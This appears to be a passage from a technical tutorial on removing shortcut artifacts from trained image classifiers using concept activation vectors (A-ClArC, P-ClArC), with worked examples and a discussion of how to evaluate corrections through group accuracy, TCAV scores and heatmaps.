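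The earlier layers must be frozen because the module changes activations after layer $l$, so the layers before it process only the real images, in which the tag still goes with horses. Suppose the module overwrites the one neuron that responds to the tag. If the earlier layers could change, they might begin to activate a second neuron whenever a tag is in the picture. The module wouldn't change that neuron, so the head could use it to detect the tag, and the loss would fall. Training would therefore favor encoding the artifact where the module doesn't correct it. Delzer and Bender give the same warning for P-ClArC.

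Dreyer and colleagues suggest that one could unfreeze the earlier layers after the correction and train further, provided the new training images don't contain the artifact. Someone who has enough such images may not need A-ClArC.

### Setting one component and leaving the rest

To turn $\mathbf a$ into $h(\mathbf a)$ in the module, Anders and colleagues set the component along the CAV to a fixed value. Simply adding the CAV would add the artifact a second time to an image that already has it.

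Let $\mathbf v$ be the CAV scaled to length 1. The number $\mathbf v^\top\mathbf a$ then says how far $\mathbf a$ extends along $\mathbf v$, and $\mathbf v\mathbf v^\top\mathbf a$ is that part of the vector. What remains, $\mathbf a-\mathbf v\mathbf v^\top\mathbf a$, is perpendicular to $\mathbf v$. We want to keep this remainder and exchange the part along $\mathbf v$ for the corresponding part of the reference point, $\mathbf v\mathbf v^\top\mathbf z$. Adding the two gives

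$$h(\mathbf a)=(I-\mathbf v\mathbf v^\top)\,\mathbf a+\mathbf v\mathbf v^\top\mathbf z .$$

We can check this by multiplying by $\mathbf v^\top$. Because $\mathbf v^\top\mathbf v=1$, the first term vanishes and $\mathbf v^\top h(\mathbf a)=\mathbf v^\top\mathbf z$ for every image. The module therefore moves each activation vector to the nearest point on a single flat surface perpendicular to $\mathbf v$, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once.

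Rearranging the terms shows what the module adds:

$$h(\mathbf a)=\mathbf a+\gamma\,\mathbf v,\qquad \gamma=\mathbf v^\top(\mathbf z-\mathbf a).$$

Dreyer and colleagues and *Reveal to Revise* (2023), another paper on correcting trained networks, present the method in this form. The amount $\gamma$ differs from image to image, and is large for an image without the artifact and close to zero for one that has it at average strength.

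Suppose a latent space has two coordinates, the first measuring the useful signal and the second the artifact. An image without the artifact has activations $\mathbf a=(3,1)$, and images with the artifact have mean activations $\mathbf z=(3.2,5)$. If the CAV is exactly right, $\mathbf v=(0,1)$. Then $\mathbf v^\top\mathbf a=1$ and $\mathbf v^\top\mathbf z=5$, so $\gamma=4$ and the augmented activations are $(3,5)$. The image gains an artifact of average strength but keeps its own signal of 3 instead of taking the reference point's 3.2.

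Now tilt the CAV to $\mathbf v=(0.6,0.8)$, which is 37 degrees off. The two components become

$$\mathbf v^\top\mathbf a=0.6\cdot3+0.8\cdot1=2.6,\qquad \mathbf v^\top\mathbf z=0.6\cdot3.2+0.8\cdot5=5.92,$$

so $\gamma=3.32$. The module adds $3.32\cdot(0.6,0.8)\approx(1.99,2.66)$ and produces about $(4.99,3.66)$. The artifact has risen by two thirds of the intended amount, and the signal has moved from 3 to almost 5 although nothing about the object in the picture has changed.

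The problem is worse for images of the other class. Suppose their signal is about 1, so a typical one without the artifact is at $(1,1)$. The tilted module moves it to about $(3.71,4.62)$. Its signal is now above the average for the class with the artifact, but the head must still learn to assign it to the other class. Part of the retraining therefore teaches the head to rely less on the useful signal.

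More generally, if an image and the reference point differ only in the artifact, and the CAV is off by an angle $\theta$, the module adds a share $\cos^2\theta$ of the artifact and displaces other features by $\sin\theta\cos\theta$ times the artifact's size. At a cosine of 0.9, which signal-CAVs exceeded on VGG-16, it adds 81% of the artifact but still displaces other features by 39% of the artifact's size. At 0.6, which classifier-based CAVs did not reach, it adds 36% and displaces other features by 48%, so the unintended change is larger than the intended one.

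### P-ClArC: taking the artifact out

P-ClArC uses the same formula, but $\mathbf z$ is now the mean activation of the images without the artifact, so that these images hardly move. If that mean is $(3.2,1)$ and the CAV is $(0,1)$, an artifact image at $(3,5)$ moves to $(3,1)$. The module acts on every image and stays in the network permanently.

In the training data, only class A has the artifact. A head that has learned to rely on it might score class A as $a_1+0.5\,a_2-2.6$, choosing A if the score is positive and B if it is negative.

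| Image | Activations | Score, original network | Score with P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, no artifact | (3.2, 1) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Class A, artifact | (3.2, 5) | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Class B, no artifact | (1, 1) | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Class B, artifact | (1, 5) | 0.9 | −1.1 |

The original network gets the first three kinds of image right and the last wrong. Training never revealed the mistake because the training set had no images of the last kind. With P-ClArC, the network gets all four right, and its weights are unchanged. The head still multiplies the second coordinate by 0.5, but that coordinate is now always 1, so it contributes a constant. The same argument covers heads with several layers, because moving $\mathbf a$ along $\mathbf v$ doesn't change $h(\mathbf a)$ or anything computed from it. As long as the module stays in place, the network's sensitivity along the CAV is exactly zero.

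If the head weren't retrained, A-ClArC's module would cause misclassifications. It would move the class B image at $(1,1)$ to $(1,5)$, which the original head assigns to A with a score of 0.9. Delzer and Bender explain that the head associates the artifact with one class, so if every image has the artifact, the head assigns nearly every image to that class until it is retrained.

P-ClArC needs no retraining when the biased head already handles artifact-free images correctly. Delzer and Bender describe a favorable case in which the artifact occurs in only one class and the biased and ideal boundaries give the same answers for images without it. The answers match exactly only if the classes are well separated. Suppose classes A and B are equally common and a share $q$ of A has the artifact. The ratio of A to B among artifact-free images is then $(1-q):1$. With $q=20\%$ this is 0.8 to 1, and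 the head learns only a slight preference for B when the artifact is absent. With $q=90\%$ it is 0.1 to 1, and the head learns to treat the artifact's absence as fairly strong evidence for B. P-ClArC makes the artifact absent from every image, so it would extend that preference to all of them, and the head would classify ambiguous images of A as B. Retraining the head with the module in place and the earlier layers frozen corrects this. Delzer and Bender expected to need something like this, since their datasets had artifacts in both classes. At $q=100\%$ P-ClArC can't be used, because the affected class has no artifact-free images from which to compute the CAV.

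Networks often have more than one artifact. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024), a later paper in the same line of work, describes P-ClArC for several artifacts, with a CAV for each and a reference point averaged over examples that have none of them. If the CAVs are linearly independent and form the columns of a matrix $V$, then $V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$, the projection onto their span, replaces $\mathbf v\mathbf v^\top$ in the formula. Each additional artifact removes another direction from the activations of every image, including images without that artifact, along with any useful information in that direction.

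### Why a classifier leans on the artifact, and why augmentation stops it

In Anders and colleagues' illustration with points in a plane, the boundary tilted as soon as some A points had an artifact, even though the vertical signal was enough to classify every point. The classifier is logistic regression, which is simple enough for us to show why the boundary tilted.

Let $t$ be 1 for an image with the artifact and 0 for one without, and let $y$ be 1 for class A and 0 for class B. The score is $s=w_1a_1+w_2t+b$, and the predicted probability of A is $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$. The logistic loss changes with the artifact's weight as follows:

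$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2}=\sum_{n:\,t_n=1}\big(\sigma(s_n)-y_n\big).$$

Only images with the artifact enter this sum. If all of them belong to A, then $y_n=1$ for each, and every term is negative because the predicted probability is always below 1. Training therefore keeps raising $w_2$, even when every image is already on the right side of the boundary, because a larger $w_2$ raises the predicted probability of A for the artifact images and so lowers the loss. The classifier can thus come to depend on a feature it doesn't need. Without a penalty on large weights, $w_2$ has no finite optimum.

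Once some images of B also have the artifact, the sum includes terms with $y_n=0$, which are positive, grow with $w_2$ and counteract the negative terms. Suppose the artifact is equally common in both classes and, within each class, unrelated to the signal. Then the artifact images are a representative sample of all images. At $w_2=0$ the predictions don't depend on the artifact, so the average of $\sigma(s_n)-y_n$ is the same for artifact images as for the whole collection. Training chooses $b$ so that the average over the whole collection is zero, and the derivative is therefore zero at $w_2=0$. Because the logistic loss is convex, $w_2=0$ is the best possible weight. Under these assumptions, balancing the artifact across the classes removes all reliance on it, provided training runs long enough to reach this minimum.

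A real head has many inputs and usually several layers, and the artifact is rarely independent of everything else within a class. The argument also holds only if the added artifact resembles the real one. If the CAV points in a different direction from the real artifact, the head learns to ignore the CAV's direction, and the derivative for the real artifact can still lead to a nonzero weight.

### How often to add the artifact

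An artifact becomes uninformative when all images have it, when none do, or when the same share of images in every class has it. P-ClArC removes it from all images, while the illustration with points in a plane gave it to the same share of each class.

For two classes, exact balance is easy to arrange. If 20% of A has the artifact and B has none, add it to 20% of B. This requires reliable artifact labels throughout, or at least a good estimate of the share in each class. Applying the module at one rate $p$ to all images is simpler, and in their latent-space corrections Anders and colleagues set $p$ to 50%. But this doesn't quite produce balance, because the images that had the artifact to begin with still have it. The share of A with the artifact becomes $q+p(1-q)$ and the share of B becomes $p$. For two equally common classes and $q=20\%$, the numbers are:

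| Rate $p$ | Share of A with artifact | Share of B with artifact | Probability of A, given the artifact | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0% | 100% | unlimited |
| 10% | 28% | 10% | 74% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 55% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 92% | 90% | 51% | 1.3 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of A for images with the artifact to the odds for images without it, and a value of 1 would mean that the artifact is useless as a clue. It equals $1+\frac{q}{p(1-q)}$, which is at least 1.25 in this example, however large $p$ becomes. The ratio stays above 1 because of the images the module doesn't change. Among those without the artifact, A is still slightly rarer than B, as in the original data, so the absence of the artifact remains a weak clue for B.

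Raising the rate from 0 to 50% turns the artifact from a perfect clue into a weak one, and going from 50% to 90% adds little. A high rate also has a disadvantage, since the head then trains on few unaltered activations, and an imperfect CAV distorts the altered ones in other ways too. A rate of 50% is a sensible compromise, though the best value presumably depends on how common the artifact is. For $q=80\%$, the odds ratio at $p=50\%$ is still 9, and adding the artifact to 80% of B alone would lower it much further.

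The clue that the artifact still gives matters less when there are many classes. If an artifact occurs in half the images of one class out of a thousand equally common ones, adding it to the activations at a rate of 50% lowers the probability of that class, given the artifact, from 100% to about 0.15%. Without any clue, the probability is 0.1%.

### Adding it to every image

Later papers describe A-ClArC differently. According to Dreyer and colleagues and *Reveal to Revise*, the method adds the artifact to the activations of all samples during retraining. Delzer and Bender likewise describe it as projecting the artifact onto every sample. This corresponds to $p=100\%$, which gives the head much less to learn from.

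When the module adds the artifact at random, the head is trained on the same image sometimes with the artifact and sometimes without, always under the same label. If the head's output differs between the two versions in a way that makes either prediction worse, the loss rises. When the module adds the artifact to every image, the head is never trained on an image without it, so it can't learn what difference the artifact makes. In the two-coordinate example, $a_2$ is then 5 for every image, so the score is $w_1a_1+(5w_2+b)$, and the training data determine only the sum in parentheses.

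The head from the table has the score $a_1+0.5\,a_2-2.6$. Retraining it to separate the classes when $a_2=5$ could leave the weight on the artifact at 0.5 and change the constant from −2.6 to −4.6. The head would then classify every training example correctly, with the same scores of 1.1 and −1.1 that the artifact-free images had before. But without the module, an ordinary class A image at $(3.2,1)$ would score $3.2+0.5-4.6=-0.9$ and be classified as B, because the absence of the artifact now counts as evidence for B.

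Ordinary training would probably not end at that solution. The loss changes five times as fast with $w_2$ as with $b$, because $w_2$ is multiplied by 5. If $w_1$ stays fixed, gradient descent lowers $w_2$ from 0.5 to about 0.12 and barely changes $b$, and the head then classifies all four kinds of image correctly. But the loss doesn't directly reward a smaller weight, so how much the reliance falls depends on the scale of the activations. If the artifact's activations were ten times smaller and its weight ten times larger, the original network would behave identically, but the same training would reduce the weight by 16% instead of 77%.

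The difficulty disappears if the module stays in the network after retraining, because every new image then also has the artifact at the same strength. A-ClArC would then be P-ClArC with a different reference point and required retraining. Delzer and Bender treat the methods as nearly identical and tested only P-ClArC. They add that adding and removing are harder to distinguish for features such as gender or a color cast, where neither value is naturally "absent". Their view is right for the version that alters every image, but not for the random version, which tries to change the head itself so that the network can work on unmodified activations afterward.

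Dreyer and colleagues add the artifact to the activations only during retraining. In their X-ray experiment, accuracy on normal images fell by just one point, so they saw nothing like the failure in the example. Anyone implementing the method should still check which version the code uses. The random version is safer if the module will later be removed.

### The first evidence

Anders and colleagues (*Information Fusion*, 2022) tested A-ClArC on colored digits and ImageNet photographs. They tested P-ClArC on the same data, as well as on the ISIC 2019 skin photographs and Adience, a set of face photographs labeled by age and gender. They concluded that the methods substantially reduced the networks' reliance on artifacts.

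The digits provide the cleanest test. In at least half of the ten colored versions of MNIST, the color had badly misled the uncorrected network, so there was a lot to correct. Color is also easy to add to any image, so the researchers could test the corrected network on real colored digits instead of relying on a CAV to imitate the color. To the extent that a network does well on these digits, it has stopped using the color, regardless of the CAV's quality. But a uniform color on a simple shape is about as easy as an artifact can be, and a small network that classifies digits has few other features that could become entangled with the color.

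The ImageNet experiment is closer to practice because the artifacts were already in the photographs and VGG-16 had learned them during ordinary training. The researchers compared corrections on the images themselves with corrections in latent space. For the latter, they froze all layers up to the chosen one and retrained the rest with the artifact added at a rate of 50%. They compared three depths in this experiment.

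Its tests used the same CAV as the retraining, so they can mislead if the CAV is inaccurate. Suppose that retraining with the tilted CAV, $(0.6,0.8)$, produces a head with weights $(0.8,-0.6)$. Its response to the CAV is $0.8\cdot0.6-0.6\cdot0.8=0$, so the head would pass the test. But its response to the real artifact, $(0,1)$, is −0.6, so the artifact would count against the class it used to favor. The ImageNet numbers therefore show that retraining can make a head ignore a given direction, but any conclusion about the artifact itself depends on the CAV. Heatmaps offer a partial check because they use the real photographs.

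The same caution applies even more strongly to P-ClArC. Its module removes all sensitivity along the CAV by construction, so a test along the CAV would be certain to succeed. Evidence has to come from images that really contain the artifact. The skin and face photographs are useful here because their artifacts are real, and they are also the kind of data in which a mistake would matter.

These experiments showed that one can change how a trained network responds to an artifact by working only with its activations. They did not settle how the two methods compare with other corrections, and later results are less favorable. For example, *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports that A-ClArC reduced reliance on an artifact but lowered accuracy on images both with and without the artifact.

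## Checking whether the corrected model uses the right reasons

A correction can fail because the network still relies on the artifact or because it now relies on another irrelevant feature. Behavioral evidence about either failure comes from recording the network's predictions on images with known contents, and internal evidence comes from examining how its output depends on activations or pixels. It makes sense to start with the behavioral tests because they don't depend on the CAV that guided the correction.

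### Accuracy with and without the artifact

The basic test compares accuracy on a clean test set with accuracy on a biased one, whose images all have the artifact. If researchers can insert the artifact, they can use the same images with and without it, so the artifact must cause any difference in accuracy. Dreyer and colleagues did this for brightness, timestamps and hidden messages. For collars, they used test portraits that already had them. A gap in accuracy there may partly reflect other differences between people who wear collars and people who don't. The standard error is also about two to three points.

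Clean accuracy alone understates how much a model relies on the wrong features. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with a translucent watermark on some of the pictures. The table shows the probability, in percent, that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture.

| Watermarks in training | Tested with 80% of dogs, 20% of cats marked | Tested with no watermarks | Tested with half of each class marked |
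|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 92.3 | 86.3 | 79.0 |
| Half of each class | 88.7 | 89.2 | 88.6 |
| None | 84.7 | 89.8 | 87.1 |

The network in the first row lost 6 points when the watermark was removed and 13 when it became equally common in both classes. The second drop is larger because a watermark on a cat pushes the prediction toward the wrong class, while a missing watermark only removes a cue.

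Accuracy on a biased set also needs to be broken down by class, because the artifact raises accuracy for the class it is associated with. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to every validation photograph, ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

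### Accuracy by group

If one can't insert the artifact, one can divide the test images into groups by class and artifact label and measure the accuracy in each group. Average-group accuracy is the unweighted mean of these accuracies, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest. Suppose a hair-color classifier is right for 98% of dark-haired people, with or without collars, 96% of blond people without collars and 40% of blond people with them. If the last group makes up 1% of the test set, ordinary accuracy is about 97%, average-group accuracy is 83% and worst-group accuracy is 40%.

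The group that matters most is usually the smallest. If it has only 20 images, a measured accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Using such small groups to choose between corrections is even riskier. Delzer and Bender found that the choice was unreliable when these groups had too few images.

### When the network turns to a second artifact

Good accuracy on biased images shows that the known artifact no longer causes many mistakes, but not what the network uses instead. If a second artifact still predicts the class in those images, relying on it will raise the accuracy.

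Li and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars to study this. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background matches the class in 95% of pictures, and so does an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The researchers then corrected networks using labels for only one of the two artifacts. One method was Group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst group. The table gives accuracies calculated from their results.

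| Network | Usual mix of images | Only background misleading | Only object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 97.8% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 29.3% |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |

Someone with labels only for the background would see a success, because even the worst combination improves by ten points. The damage appears only in the column for misleading objects, where accuracy falls by 17 points. Li and colleagues therefore report a separate accuracy gap for each artifact. Across four methods that used labels for one artifact, the gap for the unlabeled artifact grew by a factor of 1.2 to 3.9.

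Li and colleagues interpret a wider gap as increased reliance on the other artifact, but the gap can also widen when that reliance stays the same. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyzes a linear classifier in which each feature adds to the score for the correct class or subtracts from it. Suppose the object itself contributes 2, the background 2 and a watermark 3. If the background agrees with the class and the watermark misleads, the total is $2+2-3=1$, and the classifier is right. Training on images with random backgrounds removes the background's contribution, so it no longer offsets the watermark. The total is then $2-3=-1$, and the classifier is wrong, although its weight on the watermark hasn't changed. When the background and watermark both mislead, the same training raises the total from $-3$ to $-1$, so the score for the worst group improves even though it falls for images where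 only the watermark misleads.

Alavi found the same pattern in bird photographs with two artifacts. Training with random backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, and training with random watermarks lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with random backgrounds, 85.8% with random watermarks, and 98.2% with both. Alavi edited the images, but A-ClArC also makes one artifact uninformative and leaves the others alone, so it should carry the same risk.

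The size of the risk depends on how strong the other artifacts are, and those in UrbanCars are unusually strong. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer while adding watermarks to random images, which closely resembles latent augmentation. The accuracy lost on watermarked images fell from 25.4 to 5.8 points, while a measure of reliance on backgrounds barely changed, from 5.2 to 5.3. Changing the images' texture instead increased the accuracy gained on the carton class from adding a watermark, from 30 to 36 points, but ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, so the increase amounts to three photographs.

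A test for further artifacts should record how much the output changes, because counting changed predictions can miss artifacts. Alavi gave a network eight artifacts that all predicted the class. Randomizing one at a time rarely changed a prediction, because the other seven still predicted the class. A test based on changed predictions found nothing in three of five runs, while a test based on changes in the score found all eight.

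All of these tests require someone to have thought of the artifact. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, criticizes the usual evaluations because they mainly confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts and don't establish that it uses meaningful features. Swapping the object and leaving the rest of the image unchanged tests more directly whether the model uses the object. When Alavi pasted in a bird of the other class, a network trained with random backgrounds predicted the new bird's class in 90% of cases. This fell to 18% when 5% of the training edits had wrongly replaced the bird without changing the label. The test still can't show which part of the bird the network uses.

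### The TCAV score

Internal checks ask whether the head still responds to the artifact. It isn't enough to check whether the activations contain the artifact, because A-ClArC freezes the feature extractor, and the artifact is as easy to detect there after the correction as before. The usual measure of what the head does with it is the TCAV score, short for testing with concept activation vectors. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* defined it over all images of a class, but for corrections Dreyer and colleagues compute it over the set $\mathcal X_{\text{art}}$ of images with the artifact:

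$$\text{TCAV}=\frac{\big|\{\mathbf x\in\mathcal X_{\text{art}}:\nabla_{\mathbf a}\tilde f(\mathbf a(\mathbf x))\cdot\mathbf h>0\}\big|}{|\mathcal X_{\text{art}}|}.$$

The head's sensitivity for a chosen class is the product of the gradient and the CAV $\mathbf h$, and the score is the share of images with positive sensitivity. Researchers take a score near 1 to mean that the artifact counts toward the class, a score near 0 to mean that it counts against the class, and a score of 0.5 to mean that it has no consistent effect.

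The score ignores the size of the sensitivity, as its inventors pointed out. The following heads, each tested on four images, show how misleading this can be.

| Sensitivities | TCAV score | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2, 2, −2, −2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2, −2, −2, −2 | 0 | 2 |

The third head gets the ideal score even though the artifact strongly affects every prediction. The fourth does not use the artifact at all, but it gets the same score as the fifth, which treats the artifact as strong evidence against the class.

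An exactly linear head can never score 0.5. Its gradient is the same weight vector $\mathbf w$ for every image, so all the sensitivities equal $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf h$, and the score is 1 if this number is positive and 0 otherwise. If a correction has worked perfectly, $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf h=0$ for the true direction. But the estimated CAV differs from that direction by some small error $\boldsymbol\varepsilon$, so the score depends on the sign of $\mathbf w\cdot\boldsymbol\varepsilon$, which is essentially random. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, show that more data doesn't solve this. The variance of the CAV is inversely proportional to the number of images, but the score is least stable after a successful correction, because the sensitivity is then close to zero and even a tiny error can reverse its sign.

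The standard precaution is to compute many concept activation vectors (CAVs) from different sets of examples, average the scores and use a t-test to see whether the average differs from 0.5. This test was designed to show that a concept matters, not that it no longer matters after a correction. Failing to find a difference from 0.5 may only mean that there were too few runs.

Schnoor and colleagues replace each yes/no vote with $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $S$ is the sensitivity and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A sensitivity of zero counts as one half, and a larger $\alpha$ moves the other votes closer to 0 or 1. One of their recommended settings turns the score into the probability that the underlying sensitivity is positive. This score is more stable, but with enough data a negligible positive sensitivity would still score close to 1, so one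 also needs to report the size of the sensitivity.

### Testing with the vector that guided the correction

A test along the CAV that guided the correction, such as the one Anders and colleagues used on ImageNet, shares that CAV's errors. To see how much reliance it can miss, let $\mathbf v$ be the CAV and $\mathbf u$ the artifact's true direction, both of length 1 and separated by an angle $\theta$. We can write $\mathbf u=\cos\theta\,\mathbf v+\sin\theta\,\mathbf p$, where $\mathbf p$ is perpendicular to $\mathbf v$. For a gradient $\mathbf g$, the sensitivity to the real artifact is

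$$\mathbf g\cdot\mathbf u=\cos\theta\,(\mathbf g\cdot\mathbf v)+\sin\theta\,(\mathbf g\cdot\mathbf p).$$

A successful correction along the CAV makes the first term zero, and a test along the CAV measures only that term. The second term can still be as large as $\sin\theta$ times the length of the gradient, which is 44% of that length when $\cos\theta = 0.9$ and 80% when $\cos\theta = 0.6$.

If one can insert the artifact into images, it is better to measure how much this changes the output than to use a CAV. Otherwise, one can compute a new CAV from images that were not used in the correction. This removes errors specific to the original sample but not systematic ones, such as the influence of features that accompany the artifact. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes this influence as a general weakness of CAV-based scores and adds that the scores are often inconsistent between adjacent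 layers.

CAVs from support vector machines can give a model's measured sensitivity to a concept the wrong sign. In Pahde and colleagues' bird experiment, one such CAV produced a negative overall sensitivity for VGG-16 to the wing that defined the class.

### The size of the sensitivity

Dreyer and colleagues also report the average absolute sensitivity,

$$\bar S=\frac{1}{|\mathcal X_{\text{art}}|}\sum_{\mathbf x\in\mathcal X_{\text{art}}}\big|\nabla_{\mathbf a}\tilde f(\mathbf a(\mathbf x))\cdot\mathbf h\big| .$$

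Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative effects from canceling, and a head that ignores the artifact has a sensitivity of 0. But the sensitivity has no natural scale. Doubling the length of the CAV doubles the sensitivity, so the CAV needs a fixed length. Halving all of a network's class scores also halves the sensitivity, without changing which class the network chooses. Comparing the sensitivity with the typical gap between the two highest class scores is therefore safer.

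The gradient also describes only the effect of small changes in the activations. An artifact may shift them far enough to switch neurons in the head on or off, and then the gradient at the starting point predicts the artifact's effect poorly. One can instead subtract the artifact's typical shift from the activations and measure how the output changes.

These measures can disagree. After latent augmentation meant to reduce reliance on collars, VGG-16's accuracy on people with collars rose from 82.8% to 90.4% and its TCAV score moved closer to 0.5, but its average sensitivity rose from 0.92 to 0.95. Perhaps the scale of the outputs grew, or the network improved for reasons unrelated to the CAV, but the published numbers are not enough to tell which.

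### Why heatmaps don't settle the matter

A CAV test concerns one direction, so it can't detect a second artifact. Heatmaps might, since they cover the whole image. For an artifact with a known outline, Dreyer and colleagues compute the share of attribution that falls on it,

$$R_{\text{art}}=\frac{\sum_i|R_iM_i|}{\sum_j|R_j|},$$

where $R_i$ is the attribution to pixel $i$ and $M_i$ is 1 inside the outline and 0 elsewhere.

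A low heatmap share on the marked pixels doesn't guarantee a better network. On ImageNet with timestamps, the pixel penalty of Ross and colleagues reduced ResNet-18's share from 13.4% to 7.1%, while latent augmentation reduced it only to 11.3%. Yet accuracy on timestamped images was higher with latent augmentation (63.3%) than with the penalty (59.1%). The penalty trains the network to have small gradients on the marked pixels, which is close to what the heatmap measures.

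A more basic problem, according to Anders and colleagues, is that one can manipulate a network to produce arbitrary attribution maps without changing its predictions. For example, suppose two neighboring pixels always have the same value, $x_1=x_2$. The functions $f=x_1$ and $g=x_2$ then give identical predictions on every image, but the gradient of $f$ is entirely on the first pixel and that of $g$ on the second. If a person marks only the first pixel as irrelevant, a penalty on its gradient can turn $f$ into $g$, which improves the heatmap without changing the model's behavior. Anders and colleagues conclude that corrections based on an added loss term can't in general guarantee that a network uses its inputs properly.

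Heatmaps can mislead even without deliberate manipulation. Clark and colleagues tested five attribution methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation with the settings that had revealed the horse tags, on their cat and dog networks. They measured attribution in the watermarked area relative to the average over the image. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been linked to the class in training explained at most 3%. The heatmaps highlighted watermarks even for networks trained without them, and they resembled the output of an edge-detection filter, which uses no network.

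The heatmaps were arguably partly right, because the watermarks did influence the networks trained without them, which did somewhat worse when watermarks appeared. A network may also legitimately use a watermark to subtract its effect from the object beneath. So attribution to an artifact doesn't show whether the artifact is a shortcut, a distraction or part of a useful correction. The horse finding avoids this problem because Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the tag out of horse pictures and pasted it onto a car.

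Other recent tests are also discouraging. *Hide and Seek* (2026) reports on classifiers that had a shortcut available at four strengths. As a classifier relies more on the shortcut, attribution to real concepts should fall along with clean accuracy. With one CAV-based method, attribution rose instead on CelebA, and its correlation with clean accuracy was −0.84. A weaker result on a second dataset was compatible with chance. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites earlier work in which explanations looked reassuring even for untrained networks, though the paper aims overall to defend such explanations.

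Better statistics solve part of the problem. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution and tests whether the rankings differ between networks across a whole dataset. This reduces the risk of being misled by a few well-chosen examples, but it doesn't help if the attribution method responds mainly to sharp edges. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) warns that averages can also hide shortcuts that change position or occur in only some images. Heatmaps are still useful for finding possible artifacts to test by editing the images.

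### A checklist

Evidence about behavior:

- accuracy for each class on the same images with and without the artifact
- accuracy for every combination of class and known artifacts, with the number of images in each group
- the change in class scores, as well as in predictions, when one inserts or removes an artifact
- whether the prediction follows the object when one exchanges it and leaves the rest of the image alone

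Evidence about internal reliance:

- TCAV scores from several CAVs, computed from images that played no part in the correction
- the average size of the sensitivity before and after correction, relative to the gap between the highest class scores
- heatmaps of the same images before and after correction, with an editing test for anything suspicious

If inserting the artifact still changes the predictions, the network still relies on the artifact, even if the internal measures look good. The CAV is the first thing to check in that case.

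## Why some reliance on the artifact remains, and the gradient penalty as a remedy

A corrected network may still use the artifact because the CAV is inaccurate. Latent augmentation can also fall short when the CAV is exact, because training reduces the head's response to the artifact only as far as doing so lowers the classification loss. Dreyer and colleagues call this indirect regularization. Their alternative, RR-ClArC, adds a penalty on that response to the loss.

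### What augmentation leaves behind

Suppose classes A and B are equally common, and half of A's images have the artifact but none of B's do. A-ClArC then adds the artifact to each image's activations with probability $p=0.5$. In A, half of the images that lacked the artifact gain it, so the share with it rises from 50% to 75%. In B, the share rises from 0 to 50%. An image with the artifact is therefore still 1.5 times as likely to be from A as from B, while an image without it is twice as likely to be from B as from A.

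A head that makes the best use of these data will still use the artifact. For example, an image's other features might indicate a 40% probability of A, or odds of 2 to 3. If the artifact is unrelated to those features within each class, its presence multiplies the odds by 1.5, giving a probability of 50%, and its absence multiplies them by 0.5, giving 25%. The predicted probability of A is therefore twice as high with the artifact as without it, and longer training won't change that.

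In logistic regression, this corresponds to a weight of $\ln 3\approx1.1$ on the artifact. The best weight was infinite before augmentation, so this is a large improvement, but 1.1 is still enough to decide ambiguous cases. A higher rate helps only a little. At $p=0.9$ the best weight is 0.75, and it stays above 0.69 for every rate below 1.

In the version that Dreyer and colleagues describe, $p=1$, so the artifact carries no information about the class, but the head never receives artifact-free activations for comparison.

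With two classes, one could instead add the artifact to half of B and leave A alone, which balances it exactly. Some reliance may remain even then, because the classification loss is nearly flat for images that the head already classifies with confidence. Suppose positive scores mean A, negative scores mean B, and the artifact adds 2 to the score. An image of B that scores −6 without the artifact scores −4 with it, and its loss rises from 0.002 to 0.018, compared with 0.69 for an image on the boundary. Removing the reliance would reduce the loss on the confident image only slightly, so a short retraining may end long before the reliance is gone. But the artifact would still move an ambiguous image of B from −1 to +1, and into the wrong class.

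Delzer and Bender ran into this problem with a different correction, which retrains only the last layer on a small balanced set of images. In most cases, the network already classified all of those images correctly, because it had memorized the few that broke the usual pattern. The loss was therefore too small to change the weights much.

Augmentation also trains the head at only some artifact strengths, because the module always sets the artifact component to the same value, its average over the artifact images. Let $u$ be the strength of the artifact, with 0 for absent and 1 for average strength. A head with a few neurons can produce a response that rises from 0 at $u=0$ to 1 at $u=0.5$ and falls back to 0 at $u=1$. Augmentation does not correct this head, because its score is the same at $u=0$ and $u=1$, but an artifact at half strength still adds 1 to the score.

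A linear head can't behave this way, because a straight line with equal values at two points is flat everywhere. Heads with several layers can, and real artifacts come in intermediate strengths. In one of Delzer and Bender's datasets, every portrait has a watermark whose opacity varies continuously from invisible to solid. Adding random amounts of the artifact would cover more of the range, and small random amounts act much like a penalty on the gradient.

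### Penalizing the response itself

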